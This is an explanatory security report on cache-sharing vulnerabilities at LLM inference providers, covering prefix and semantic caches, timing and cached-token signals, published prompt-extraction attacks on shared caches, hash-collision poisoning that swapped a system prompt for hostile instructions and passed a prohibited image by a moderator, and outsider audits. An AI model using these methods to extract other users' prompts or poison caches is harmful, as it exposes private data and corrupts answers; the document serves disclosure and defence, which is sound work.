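# Disclosing and fixing cache-sharing vulnerabilities at LLM inference providers

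## What do LLM providers share between customers, and how does it leak?

Most organisations that use a large language model (LLM) send their prompts to a provider, a company that runs the model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API). The provider serves many customers, called tenants, from the same machines. To save computation, it stores the processed form of recent prompts in a cache and reuses it when a new prompt begins the same way. A cache-sharing vulnerability exists when data cached for one tenant speeds up another tenant's requests. The second tenant can notice the speed-up and infer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

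Security researchers call this a timing side channel, a leak in which the time an operation takes reveals data that the observer is not allowed to read. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) compares it with Meltdown and Spectre, two well-known attacks on processors that also relied on telling fast cache hits from slow cache misses.

Four terms from security practice come up whenever somebody reports such a flaw.

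- Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw in private and publishing after an agreed or announced delay. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is a standard handbook for it.
- An embargo is the period in which the parties keep the details private; Gu and colleagues gave providers 60 days.
- A CVE record is the catalogue entry that attaches a description to a flaw's public identifier, its CVE ID.
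- A CVSS score is a number from 0 to 10 that expresses how severe a flaw is.

### Prefill, decode and the stored tensors

An LLM works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes two stages in serving a request. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time. A customer who streams the answer can time both stages. The time to first token (TTFT), measured from when the request is sent, consists mostly of queueing and prefill. The gaps between later tokens mostly reflect decode. Caching a prompt shortens prefill, which reduces the TTFT.

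During prefill the model computes three vectors for each token in each attention layer: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to calculate how much weight each one gets, then mixes their values in those proportions. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* gives the example of someone sitting by a river bank. The word "river" shifts the meaning of "bank" from money towards water, and the stored keys and values already contain the result of that computation. If a later prompt repeats the sentence and adds that the day was cloudy, the model has to process only the added words.

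The KV cache consists of stored arrays of keys and values, called KV tensors. Within a single request, it lets the engine generate each new token without processing the entire text again. Prefix caching, which providers usually call prompt caching, keeps the tensors after the request ends and reuses them for any later prompt that starts with the same tokens.

Almost all chat models are decoder-only Transformers, in which each token attends only to the tokens before it, so the tensors reused for a shared prefix are exactly those the model would have recomputed. The tensors at position 500, for example, depend only on tokens 1 to 500, so a different ending cannot alter them. Prefix reuse would fail in an encoder, where every token attends to every other, because changing the last word would change the tensors of the first. Since each token's tensors depend on everything before it, a match has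 to start at the very first token. Suppose, as Gu and colleagues do, that the cache holds "The quick brown fox jumps". A prompt that reads "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the first four words, but "A quick brown fox jumps" can reuse nothing because its first word is different.

Some newer models complicate the rule by combining ordinary attention with sliding-window attention, which covers only a recent stretch of text, and recurrent layers, which carry a running state. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes how the open-source serving engine SGLang handles them. Ordinary KV tensors stay valid along the whole matched prefix, but a recurrent state is valid only at the exact point where the engine saved a copy. SGLang therefore reuses the prompt only up to the deepest point where the cached data for every component is valid. Matches are coarser in these models as a result, but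 hits and misses still differ.

### How an engine finds a match

vLLM, another widely used open-source engine, cuts each prompt into blocks of B tokens (16 by default) and computes a hash for every full block. A hash is a short fingerprint that, for practical purposes, only identical input produces. Each block's hash also takes in the hash of the block before it. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the chain in this form, where H is the hash function:

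```
h_0 = H(tokens 0 to B-1)
h_j = H(h_(j-1), tokens jB to (j+1)B-1)      for j = 1, 2, 3, ...
```

In this example of the chaining, each word is one token and each block holds four. A clinic's software sends prompt 1, and someone later sends prompt 2.

| Block | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Lookup for prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | You are a clinic | You are a clinic | hit |
| 1 | assistant. Summarise the file | assistant. Summarise the file | hit |
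| 2 | of Maria Lopez today | of Peter Novak today | miss |
| 3 | and list every medicine | and list every medicine | miss |

The prompts share their first nine tokens, but the engine reuses only eight, because it caches full blocks and the ninth token is in a block that differs. Block 3 contains the same words in both prompts but still misses the cache, because its hash includes the hash of block 2. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives a similar example, with ten shared tokens and eight reused.

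How much two prompts can share thus depends on where they first differ. With blocks of 16 tokens, a difference at token 1,990 of a long prompt leaves about 124 blocks reusable, and a difference at token 5 leaves none. Many applications put long fixed instructions first and the user's text last because that order gets the most out of the cache, but Addagada points out that it also exposes the most.

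SGLang also reuses shared prefixes, but it stores them in a radix tree, where prompts with a common opening share a path from the root and branch where they diverge. Before prefill, the engine searches the tree for the longest prefix of the new prompt that it can reuse. A tree that matches single tokens would find all nine shared tokens in the clinic example, which lets an observer measure the shared prefix more precisely than vLLM's blocks do. Operators can also choose to match in larger pages, and LMSYS used 64-token pages in its own benchmarks.

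The basic cache key is a hash of the prompt's tokens alone, so requests that begin with the same tokens hit the same cached blocks, whichever customer sent them. An operator who wants separation has to add something to the key. vLLM accepts a cache salt for this purpose, a value shared only by requests from the same trusted group.

Commercial providers publish less about how their caches work, but what they publish is similar. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a cumulative hash of everything up to a breakpoint, a marked position in the prompt. The lookup starts there and moves back over at most 20 positions, looking for an entry that an earlier request wrote. OpenAI also checks a limited set of boundaries, from the longest prefix to the shortest. A guess about somebody else's prompt would have to be correct all the way to one of these boundaries, which is harder than matching the next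 block of 16 tokens.

A prefix's length and age limit whether it can be in the cache. OpenAI caches prefixes of at least 1,024 tokens on GPT-5.6 and later models, and Anthropic's newest models have a minimum of 512 tokens, so a short question sent on its own leaves no entry. Anthropic keeps entries for five minutes by default and resets the timer whenever a request uses them. OpenAI's default for the same recent models is at least 30 minutes, with a 12-hour option. vLLM sets no fixed lifetime and evicts the least recently used blocks when it needs memory.

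### Caches that store answers

LLM serving also uses other kinds of cache, and they leak differently. A prefix cache saves part of the work of reading a prompt, but the model still generates a fresh answer. OpenAI says its prompt cache holds KV tensors, not tokens. A tenant who gets a hit therefore learns only that a match occurred and does not receive another tenant's text.

An exact-response cache stores finished answers and returns one when a later prompt is identical to the original. A semantic cache does the same when the prompts are only similar in meaning. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Biton and Friedman (2026), in *From Exact Hits to Close Enough*, define a hit as two embeddings being "close enough" under some measure of distance. *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) makes the same distinction between reusing model states, which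 requires shared tokens, and reusing responses, which requires judging that an old answer still fits a new question.

Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway (an intermediary that forwards customers' requests to providers), offers both kinds of response cache in its *ai-cache* plugin. The plugin first looks for an identical prompt by its hash. If the operator has turned on semantic matching, it then searches for the nearest stored embedding and accepts it above a similarity threshold, 0.95 by default. In the documentation's example, the operator has lowered the threshold to 0.92, so the question "Can you explain what Apache APISIX is?" receives the stored answer to "What is Apache APISIX?". Their similarity is 0.9487, slightly too low for a match at the default threshold.

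A sharing mistake is more serious here. Apache APISIX warns that when several consumers use the same route, the plugin could serve one consumer a response produced for another. The setting that separates consumers is off by default. The following is a simplified version of Addagada's classification of the four mechanisms.

| Cache | What it stores | What counts as a match | What a hit reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
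| Block prefix cache (vLLM) | KV tensors | identical full blocks from the first token | how many blocks matched |
| Radix-tree prefix cache (SGLang) | KV tensors | longest identical token prefix | the length of the match |
| Exact-response cache | finished answers | identical prompt | that someone sent this whole prompt |
| Semantic cache | finished answers | embedding above a similarity threshold | that someone sent something similar |

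A salt can separate customers in a cache that matches prompts by hash, because it makes their hashes differ. A semantic cache matches prompts by meaning, which a salt doesn't change, so it needs a separate index for each customer.

### Who shares with whom

The sharing scope is the group within which one request can reuse another's entries. Gu and colleagues distinguish three.

With per-user caching, a request can match only that user's earlier requests, so nothing passes between users. With per-organisation caching, users in the same organisation share cache entries. Gu and colleagues rate this risk as slight, though an employee might learn something about a chief executive's prompts. With global caching, a request can match any customer's entry, and the risk is highest. Anthropic's documentation adds a scope between user and organisation, the workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's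 account.

Sharing a cache within an organisation, the middle scope, is riskier than it sounds when the organisation is a deployer, meaning one that builds a product on a provider's model. A deployer may send the prompts of thousands of unrelated people through one account, and to the provider they all look like one organisation. Gu and colleagues take some reassurance from the owner's control over who belongs to an organisation, but this is less reassuring when the members' prompts come from unrelated people. OpenAI's guide recommends a separate cache key for each of the deployer's customers, partly to prevent "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits candidate prompts and watches for hits.

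A request can miss the cache even when it shares a cache scope with the request that created the entry. OpenAI keeps cached states on individual machines, and a request can use an entry only if it reaches a machine that holds it. OpenAI's routing makes this more likely because it is based partly on a hash of the prompt's first tokens, which tends to send prompts with similar openings to the same machine.

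### Two signals a customer can see

Anyone who can send a request can measure the TTFT. Gu and colleagues limit the answer to one token, so the total response time equals the TTFT. They also found that more than half of the 17 providers they tested returned a server-side timing with each response, often in an undocumented header.

Addagada measured the gap on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor, with the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct running under vLLM. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the engine had to compute the prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when the cache held it. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. The saving fell from about 117 milliseconds to about 65, as expected, since there was less work to skip. Oddly, the cached time was slightly higher for the shorter prefix, so these results are better evidence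 that the saving grows with prefix length than of any precise formula for it.

Such measurements can easily go wrong because a supposedly cold prompt may already be in the cache. Addagada gave every cold request a unique beginning and checked the server's counters, which showed a 0.7% hit rate in the cold runs. A repeat using a smaller model under the llama.cpp engine on an Apple M4, with a 781-token prefix, gave 1,861 milliseconds cold and 173 milliseconds cached. The gap evidently comes from prefix caching itself rather than from something specific to vLLM.

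However, the A100 times come from counters inside the server, so they exclude network delays. A customer would see the same gap obscured by those delays and by varying load, and on a commercial service the gap itself can be small. In OpenAI's test, cached requests were only 7% faster at 1,024 tokens, compared with 67% faster at 150,000 tokens or more. One fast response near the minimum length is therefore weak evidence of a cache hit, and an observer would need many samples or a long shared prefix.

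The second signal is the cached-token count, which many APIs report as the number of input tokens that came from the cache. OpenAI's sample response lists 1,920 cached tokens out of 2,006, and the example in xAI's *Prompt Caching* lists 98 out of 125. Anthropic returns the same information in a field named cache_read_input_tokens. The count helps customers understand their bills, since providers charge a tenth of the normal input price or less for cached tokens on many current models. Reading it requires no timing, so network noise doesn't affect it. If customers share a cache, a single response can show that a prefix was in the cache and roughly how far the match extended. OpenAI rounds the count down to a multiple of 128 for older models and reports the exact boundary for GPT-5.6 and later.

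Neither signal reveals who sent the earlier prompt, and it may have been the observer. A probe normally writes its own text into the cache, so repeating a guess can produce a hit even if nobody else ever sent that text.

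## What can one customer learn about another?

How much a cache hit reveals depends mostly on what the attacker already knows. In the earlier example, the clinic's software sends a fixed instruction followed by "Summarise the file of Maria Lopez today". Anyone who knows that wording and shares the clinic's cache can send the same prompt and learn, often from a single response, whether the clinic recently asked about Maria Lopez. An attacker who has never seen the clinic's prompts has to guess them from scratch, which is far harder, and no published study has demonstrated it on a commercial service.

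### Four goals and what they cost

Addagada orders an attacker's goals by how many guesses each one takes. The table shows this order for a cache with 16-token blocks and a model with a 152,000-token vocabulary.

| Goal | What the attacker already knows | Guesses, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test (confirm one text) | the whole text | 1 |
| Pick the right text from a list | all the candidates | one per candidate |
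| Fill in one field of a template | everything except the field | one per possible value, e.g. 10^8 for an eight-digit account number |
| Reconstruct free text | nothing | about 10^83 per block |

The enormous last figure comes from all-or-nothing matching. A block produces a hit only if all 16 tokens are right, so a guess with 15 correct tokens looks the same as a guess with none. In a cache that matches single tokens, the attacker can settle the first token before moving on to the second, and the possibilities add up instead of multiplying:

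```
one block of 16:   152,000^16     = about 10^83 guesses
token by token:    16 x 152,000   = about 2.4 million guesses
```

Both figures overstate the difficulty, because real text is much more predictable than random tokens. But even if a good language model could narrow every token down to ten candidates, a block would still have 10^16 possible contents, far too many to try through an API.

Block size doesn't protect against a membership test, because the attacker supplies the whole text. Addagada gives the example of a bank whose software sends "Show transactions for account" followed by a number and a month. Finding an unknown eight-digit account number could take 10^8 guesses, or between 10^4 and 10^6 if the attacker knows the branch or issuer prefix, but checking a known number takes one guess. An attacker with a list of account numbers could check them all and learn which customers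 the bank's software had recently dealt with, and roughly when. The attacker must also know the other tokens in the same 16-token block, so if the user's own words follow the account number within that block, the attacker has to guess them too.

Commercial providers cache only prefixes of several hundred tokens or more, but short templates like the bank's can still be cached because the fixed instructions at the start of a prompt count towards the minimum. For many products, these instructions are public. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected 17 public prompt openings from the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. All are longer than 1,024 tokens. Fifteen contain nothing that changes between runs, such as a date or a folder name, so an outsider can reproduce them exactly.

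Sun and colleagues also list possible uses for a membership test. It could confirm that a company uses a confidential system prompt (the fixed instructions an application puts before each user's text), or that a supposedly leaked prompt is genuine. It could also show that some customer is processing a particular document. A hit does not name the customer, but this anonymity protects them less when few customers share the cache or when the text itself contains a name.

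A customer can test whether someone else sent a text with a single request only if the signal is clear, such as a reported cached-token count. Response time is less reliable, and repeating the measurement doesn't easily help, because the first probe caches the text. On the APIs where Gu and colleagues detected caching, they could identify a moderate share of cache hits with almost no false alarms, but the remaining hits were hard to tell from misses. A very fast response is therefore good evidence that someone sent the text, but a slow one is weak evidence that nobody did.

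### Reconstruction in the laboratory

Most attempts to recover unknown text have targeted SGLang, whose tree can match single tokens. They all use roughly the same method, in which the attacker's language model proposes likely next tokens and the attacker uses the shared cache to find out which one is right.

In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) targeted the system prompt of a chatbot they ran on a local network. They drew 200 victim prompts from a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic ones, trained the guessing model on the rest, and checked each guess by its effect on the TTFT. That effect is tiny for a single token. They estimate that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 0.45 milliseconds to process one token and almost no time to load it from the cache. With one timing per guess, they detected 88% of hits and mistook 10% of misses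 for hits. With ten timings, these figures improved to 99% and 0.3%.

The attack reached 89.0% accuracy per token and took an average of 5.57 guesses for each token it recovered. Each guess required ten timings of the candidate and ten of a comparison prompt, for a total of 111.46 requests per token. But it recovered only the beginning of most prompts. Among the 100 prompts where it was most successful, it recovered an average of 11.58 tokens, roughly an opening phrase. The longest recovery was 81 tokens. Song and colleagues gave up on a position after 80 wrong guesses, and they attribute the short recoveries to the guessing model because the timing was accurate enough.

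*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that avoids timing single tokens by observing the order in which SGLang answers requests. By default, SGLang first served the waiting requests with the longest match in the cache, so a correct guess could be answered before the wrong ones even if it matched only one more token. Wu and colleagues ran Llama2-13B on a single A100 and gave the attacker the same model for guessing.

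The reported success rates are 95% for an attacker with no background knowledge, 98% for one who knows the user's input and wants the template, and 99% for one who knows the template and wants the input. These rates count partial recoveries as successes. Without background knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions. It did much worse on 180 prompts from PromptBase, a prompt marketplace. These prompts contain odd formatting, emojis and typing errors. The attack fully recovered 56 of them, partly recovered 102 and failed on 22, which counts as a success rate of 87%.

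The attack worked much better when the attacker knew the template, recovering the complete user input for 170 of the 180 marketplace prompts. In one case, it took 60 requests to recover the gender, age, weight and height that a user had entered into a fitness template. The request counts exclude the filler requests that the attack also needs, so the real traffic would be heavier. Rare words also took more guesses. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. The attack was less effective on a busy server. Once Wu and colleagues simulated more than 200 users, new requests began to push the target out of memory before the attack could finish.

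Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTILEAK*, kept the order signal and improved the guessing. They assume an attacker who knows the victim's field, such as medicine or finance, and can train a model on public text from it. Ordinary training did not help enough with technical terms. After the words "Patient presents", their model ranked "skin" only 478th among next tokens. Further training on such hard cases reduced the number of requests per token by a factor of up to 12.48 compared with an untrained guesser. The largest reduction was for a fairly small model, with 3 billion parameters, on a set of financial questions. Attackers can therefore need fewer requests than the older papers reported, and the number will probably fall further as guessing models improve. However, better guesses do not make a hit easier to detect over a noisy connection, and Wang and colleagues also assume that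 attacker and victim share a cache.

vLLM's blocks rule out this token-by-token approach, so Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, went after templates. Their attacker knows the fixed wording of a medical question-answering service and has to fill in the patient's details. The attack found the exact disease in 62% of cases but the exact description of symptoms in only 13.5%. That gap is what the ordering of goals predicts. Diseases come from a limited list, while a description of symptoms is close to free text.

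Semantic caches are easier to probe because a rough paraphrase is enough for a hit. Zheng and colleagues tested a legal assistant with such a cache and recovered the meaning of users' questions in 43% to 100% of cases. Song and colleagues tested the open-source cache GPTCache with its default settings and distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy after one trial and 95.4% after five. The attacker learns only the subject of a question, not its exact wording, unless the cache also returns the stored answer.

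It is tempting to line these results up and conclude that one attack is stronger than another, but they measure different things.

| Attack | Engine | What the attacker knows | Main result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird, Song and colleagues | SGLang | similar system prompts | 89.0% | accuracy per token |
| PromptPeek, Wu and colleagues | SGLang | nothing, the template or the input | 95% to 99% | prompts recovered fully or partly |
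| InputSnatch, Zheng and colleagues | vLLM | the template | 62% | exact disease names |
| OptiLeak, Wang and colleagues | SGLang | the victim's field | factor of 12.48 | saving in requests per token, at best |

Addagada makes the same point, that success rates are comparable only between attackers with the same goal and prior knowledge. Summaries in later papers also need checking. Addagada credits Early Bird with a 100% success rate on vLLM and SGLang, but Song and colleagues ran that attack on SGLang and report 89.0%.

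### Reconstruction on commercial services

Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts from real APIs but failed. In preliminary experiments, they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Such an attack must get every token right, because a single mistake breaks the prefix and makes all later guesses useless. They also could not average out the noise by repeating a guess, since the repeat might hit the cache entry created by their own earlier attempt.

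They also doubted that Early Bird threatened real services. The attack ran without internet delays, used knowledge of what the victims' prompts looked like and relied on clearing the cache between measurements. They estimated that it needed more than 200 measurements per token, a figure from an earlier version of the paper. They did not rule out extraction, and they expected prompts that put private details into a known template to be easier targets.

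Some later papers describe this result imprecisely. For example, Wang and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues for the view that extraction takes an impractically large number of requests. But Gu and colleagues faced a more basic obstacle in their experiments. They could not detect the signal for a single token, and sending more requests would not necessarily have solved that.

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues got past this obstacle by reading the cached-token count instead of measuring time. They tested one production route, where customers of a gateway reached a Grok model through a shared cache. They used one of their own accounts as the victim and had it send about 960 words of known text followed by eight secret words. Each secret word was one of four possible single-token words. A second account recovered all eight in order.

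The secret held only 16 bits of information, slightly less than a random five-digit code, because eight positions with four options each allow 4^8 = 65,536 sequences. Someone who could test only complete sequences might need all 65,536 guesses, but Sun and colleagues worked position by position and had to judge just 32 candidates.

The experiment took 258 requests. The attacking account sent 128 to recover the words, and the victim account sent two. The other 128 were a control, which a real attacker could skip, that repeated the procedure without the victim's text. No candidate stood out in the control, so the signal must have come from the victim's entry and not from the attacker's own probes.

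Sun and colleagues calculated how many requests larger targets would take with the same checks. Eight words from a list of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests. A valid twelve-word cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrase, drawn from the same list, would take 136,034. Even at ten requests per second, the recovery phrase would take almost four hours, and the victim's entry would have to stay cached and reachable the whole time.

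Their other experiments show how easily the chain breaks:

- Two live runs with eight candidates per position had to stop early. The right word stood out at all seven positions they evaluated, but in each run one wrong candidate missed the shared entry altogether, which left nothing to compare it with.
- Rounded counts hide most single tokens. In a test with 192 positions, exact counts identified the right word every time, but counts in steps of eight tokens did so at only 16 or 17 positions.
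- Tiny error rates add up. If one comparison in 100,000 went wrong, the longer local searches would pick at least one wrong word about 23% of the time.

None of these obstacles is a security control. Providers choose their routing and rounding for other reasons, and a change that makes the cache more efficient could also make extraction easier. A little prior knowledge also helps the attacker. In a local test on openings of real chatbot conversations, the guesser could recover 64.5% of the openings up to the ninth token when it knew the first token, compared with 18.9% when it didn't.

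None of these studies documents an attack on a real customer. Song, Wu, Zheng, Wang and their colleagues recovered test prompts on systems they had set up themselves, and Gu and colleagues audited the APIs with random letters. Sun and colleagues controlled every victim account and invented every secret. The lack of documented attacks is somewhat reassuring about reconstruction, which requires many nearly identical requests that a provider could notice. It is much less reassuring about membership tests, because a single probe looks like any other short request and the victim sees nothing unusual. For now, the realistic danger is to deployers whose prompts follow a known template and contain a name, an account number or some other value whose possibilities an outsider can list.

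### When reused tensors carry someone else's text

Ordinary prefix caching, which requires a match to start at the first token, does not pass one customer's words on to another. Some newer systems relax that requirement. They store the tensors for a passage, such as a document that many users ask about, and reuse them wherever the passage appears. This is attractive in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where an application looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. But the tensors also depend on the text that preceded the passage when the model computed them, and that text may have come from someone else.

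*KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for this kind of reuse, revealed the consequence by accident. Its developers placed a family name before a passage, kept only the passage's tensors and used them to answer a question. The name occasionally appeared in the answer, although it was in neither the cached passage nor the new prompt. They describe this as a brief observation, not a security study, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in a live service. The finding led them to stop generating reusable caches from prompts that contain user-specific text.

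The same dependence lets an attacker influence answers. *HijackKV* (2026) considers an attacker who puts a hostile prefix before a passage, so that the stored tensors push later users towards a false answer. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) extends the search for cache hits to these systems. A provider that moves from prefix caching to more flexible reuse therefore needs a new security review, even if its old cache was safe.

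### When different inputs share an entry

A cache can also return the wrong entry when two different inputs have the same key. The victim then gets an answer based on text they never sent. This is a failure of integrity, meaning the output is wrong, whereas a timing leak is a failure of confidentiality.

*Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, NDSS 2026) traced such collisions to two kinds of mistake. The first is a weak hash function. vLLM, LMDeploy, AIBrix and several other engines computed their prefix-cache keys with fast functions that offer no protection against deliberate collisions. SGLang's tree of tokens did not have this problem. On vLLM 0.6.4, a search of about 30 minutes on two processor cores produced a colliding prompt, and the engine then reused the wrong tensors every time. In the test, hostile instructions replaced an application's system prompt and changed the name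 of a software package in code the model wrote. In a shared cache, this would affect everyone whose requests began with that system prompt.

vLLM had already issued a security advisory about this weakness in February 2025, under the identifier CVE-2025-25183. The engine relied on Python's built-in hash function, and a change in Python 3.12 had made part of its input predictable, so an attacker could work out collisions in advance.

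The second mistake is in serialisation, the step that turns an input into a string of bytes before hashing. For images, vLLM hashed the raw pixel values but left out the width and height. An image of 100 by 200 pixels could therefore have the same key as one of 200 by 100 with the same values in the same order, even if one showed a recognisable scene and the other looked like noise. Wu, Ying and colleagues used this to get a prohibited picture past an automated moderator, which checked the cached data of a harmless picture instead.

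The researchers also poisoned GPTCache without a hash collision by storing a harmful answer under a question that resembled a common one. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, later questions received the harmful answer 75% of the time. Each successful attack in the study cost much less than a dollar.

Cache poisoning has practical limits. A popular system prompt is hard to replace because constant use keeps it in the cache, although a prompt that includes the date needs a new entry every day. vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix have since adopted fixes. Giving each customer a separate cache would stop one customer from poisoning another's answers, but it would not protect the image moderator, because both pictures pass through the moderator's own account and so share a cache. Only a sound hash over the complete input would protect the moderator.

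### What caching reveals about the model

Customers can also use the cache to learn about the provider. Among Transformers, only decoder-only models allow prefix reuse, so a cache hit on a prompt with a new ending is evidence that the model is decoder-only. This reveals little about a chat model, since almost all chat models are decoder-only. It is more informative for an embedding model, which can be an encoder or a decoder, and the provider may regard that choice as a trade secret.

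Gu and colleagues found such hits in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and concluded that it is a decoder-only model, which OpenAI had not made public. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the API was returning stored results for similar prompts, by checking that the embedding changed when the prompt's ending changed. Their conclusion assumes that the model is a Transformer.

They also noticed a smaller clue. When they sent the same text repeatedly, the values in the fast responses differed from those in most of the slow ones by about 0.00001 to 0.0001. They guess that OpenAI stored the cached tensors at a lower numerical precision. An observer can learn all of this from their own prompts, so giving each customer a separate cache would protect people's data but wouldn't stop this leak.

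## How can an outsider prove that a cache is shared?

An outsider can test for a shared cache without access to the provider's servers by opening two accounts. One account plays the victim and sends a long text that nobody else would send. The other plays the attacker and sends a text with the same opening. If the attacker's request hits the cache, the entry must have come from the victim's account, so the two accounts share a cache. The hard parts are recognising a hit from noisy response times and deciding what to conclude when no hit appears.

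### An audit based on timing

In their audit, Gu and colleagues used a statistical test to try to refute the null hypothesis that nothing the victim sends affects how quickly the API answers the attacker. If this hypothesis is true, prompts that match the victim's should take as long as new ones, apart from random variation.

Every prompt in the audit consists of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. Common tokenizers turn each letter into one token, so all prompts have the same length. Random letters also rule out accidental hits, since the chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 tokens is below 10^-25. The audit collects two sets of times:

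- For a cache miss, it sends a new random prompt and measures the TTFT.
- For a cache hit, the victim sends a random prompt one or more times. The attacker then sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens (95%) and a different ending, and the audit measures the attacker's TTFT.

The audit repeats each procedure 250 times in random order, so that a busy period at the provider affects both sets. An exact-response cache could also speed up an identical prompt, so a hit on a prompt with a different ending suggests prefix caching.

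A one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two sets. For every possible time limit, it calculates what share of each set finished within that limit. Its statistic, D, is the largest lead that the hit attempts have over the misses at any limit. The p-value is the probability of a lead at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. For two sets of 250, a standard approximation gives:

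```
p = exp(-2 x D^2 x (250 x 250) / (250 + 250)) = exp(-250 x D^2)
```

Suppose 60% of the hit attempts but only 30% of the misses finish within 400 milliseconds, and no other time limit gives a larger lead. Then D is 0.30 and p is about 1.7 × 10^-10. A lead of 0.20 would give a p of about 4.5 × 10^-5, which many fields would accept as strong evidence. Gu and colleagues required a p of 10^-8 or less, which takes a lead of roughly 0.27. Such a strict threshold makes a false accusation very unlikely, but it also makes weak sharing easier to miss.

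They tightened the threshold further when they ran several tests on one API, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. In most rounds they let the victim send its prompt once, then 5 times, then 25 times, and stopped at the first significant result. They divided the threshold by three to allow for these attempts, and again by two if they tested both the client's and the server's timings. The strictest threshold was therefore about 1.7 × 10^-9.

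The audit had four rounds, and an API advanced only if the previous round had detected caching:

1. One user sends identical prompts, with 25 victim requests before each probe.
2. One user sends prompts with the same prefix but different endings.
3. Two users in the same organisation do the same.
4. Two users in different organisations do the same.

The researchers skipped the third round if an API had no organisations feature or they had no access to it. Testing in this order saves money, but an API whose cache goes undetected in the first round is never tested for sharing between customers.

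A test with 25 victim requests per probe takes 6,750 requests and about 34 million input tokens. The chat APIs charged $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens at the time, so each test cost between $1.69 and $8.44. A test with one victim request per probe needs a ninth as many tokens.

### What the audit found in autumn 2024

Gu and colleagues ran the audit from California in September and early October 2024. They detected caching at 8 of 17 providers and global sharing at 7: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. These results describe the services at that time, and several providers changed their caches after hearing about the results.

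| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | Average precision (client / server timing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | global | 25 | 0.80 / none |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | global | 5 | 0.84 / none |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | global | 1 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | global | 5 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | global | 25 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
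| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | global | 1 | 0.90 / none |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | global | 1 | none / 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | organisation | 1 | 0.84 / none |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | organisation | 1 | 0.79 / 0.86 |

Average precision measures how well a single response time separates the hit attempts from the misses. Perfect separation scores 1.00, and guessing scores about 0.5 when the two sets are the same size. At Replicate, every hit attempt was faster than every miss, which gave a p-value of 8.6 × 10^-150, the smallest that two sets of 250 can produce. Lepton scored about 0.7, so one response often left an attacker unsure whether it had hit the cache, although 250 pairs together proved the sharing beyond reasonable doubt. The scores somewhat understate how recognisable a real hit was, because some of the hit attempts probably missed the cache.

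Each of the seven providers shared a cache globally for at least one tested model. OpenAI shared its embedding model's cache globally but kept GPT-4o mini's within each organisation. Azure also shared the embedding model's cache globally, but the audit detected no caching for GPT-4o mini. The results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had documented, which is good evidence that the audit can distinguish between sharing scopes.

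Prompt length affected average precision more than model size did. On three of the APIs with global sharing, average precision was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance as prompts became very short. It also fell when the two prompts shared less of their text. On Fireworks, average precision had no clear relationship with model size.

### A test with four requests

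If a provider reports how many tokens were cached, an outsider can mostly do without statistics. Sun and colleagues used this count in a test with two accounts, A and B, and two long random texts, P and P′, that nobody had sent before. In the table, h is any number of cached tokens above zero.

| Request | Count if A and B share a cache | Count if they do not | What the request checks |
|---|---|---|---|
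| A sends P | 0 | 0 | P is new |
| B sends P | h | 0 | whether B can reach A's entry |
| A repeats P | h | h | the cache works and still holds P |
| B sends P′ | 0 | 0 | B doesn't get hits on unrelated text |

For example, when two customers of a gateway reached OpenAI through the same credential, the counts were [0, 1408, 1408, 0]. When each customer had a credential with its own cache, the counts were [0, 0, 1408, 0].

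The pattern [0, h, h, 0] proves that B's request read something that A's request had put in the cache, because nobody else would realistically have sent the same long random text. One such result shows a leak, but only from A to B, on that route and at that time. It doesn't show why the accounts share a cache. The fault could lie with the provider, or with a gateway that presents two customers to the provider as one.

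The pattern [0, 0, h, 0] proves less. It shows that caching worked for A and that B got no hit on this occasion. The accounts may have separate caches, or B's request may have gone to a different machine. Two accounts that share a cache can also produce this pattern if A's first entry isn't ready when B sends P. B's request may then write P to the cache, and A's repeat may read that entry. An auditor can reduce this risk by checking that A gets a hit on P before B sends it.

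If A's repeat also returns zero, the test can't show whether the cache is shared, because there may have been no entry for B to find. Sun and colleagues call this result inconclusive, as they do when the responses come from different versions of the model or when an error or retry affects only some of the requests.

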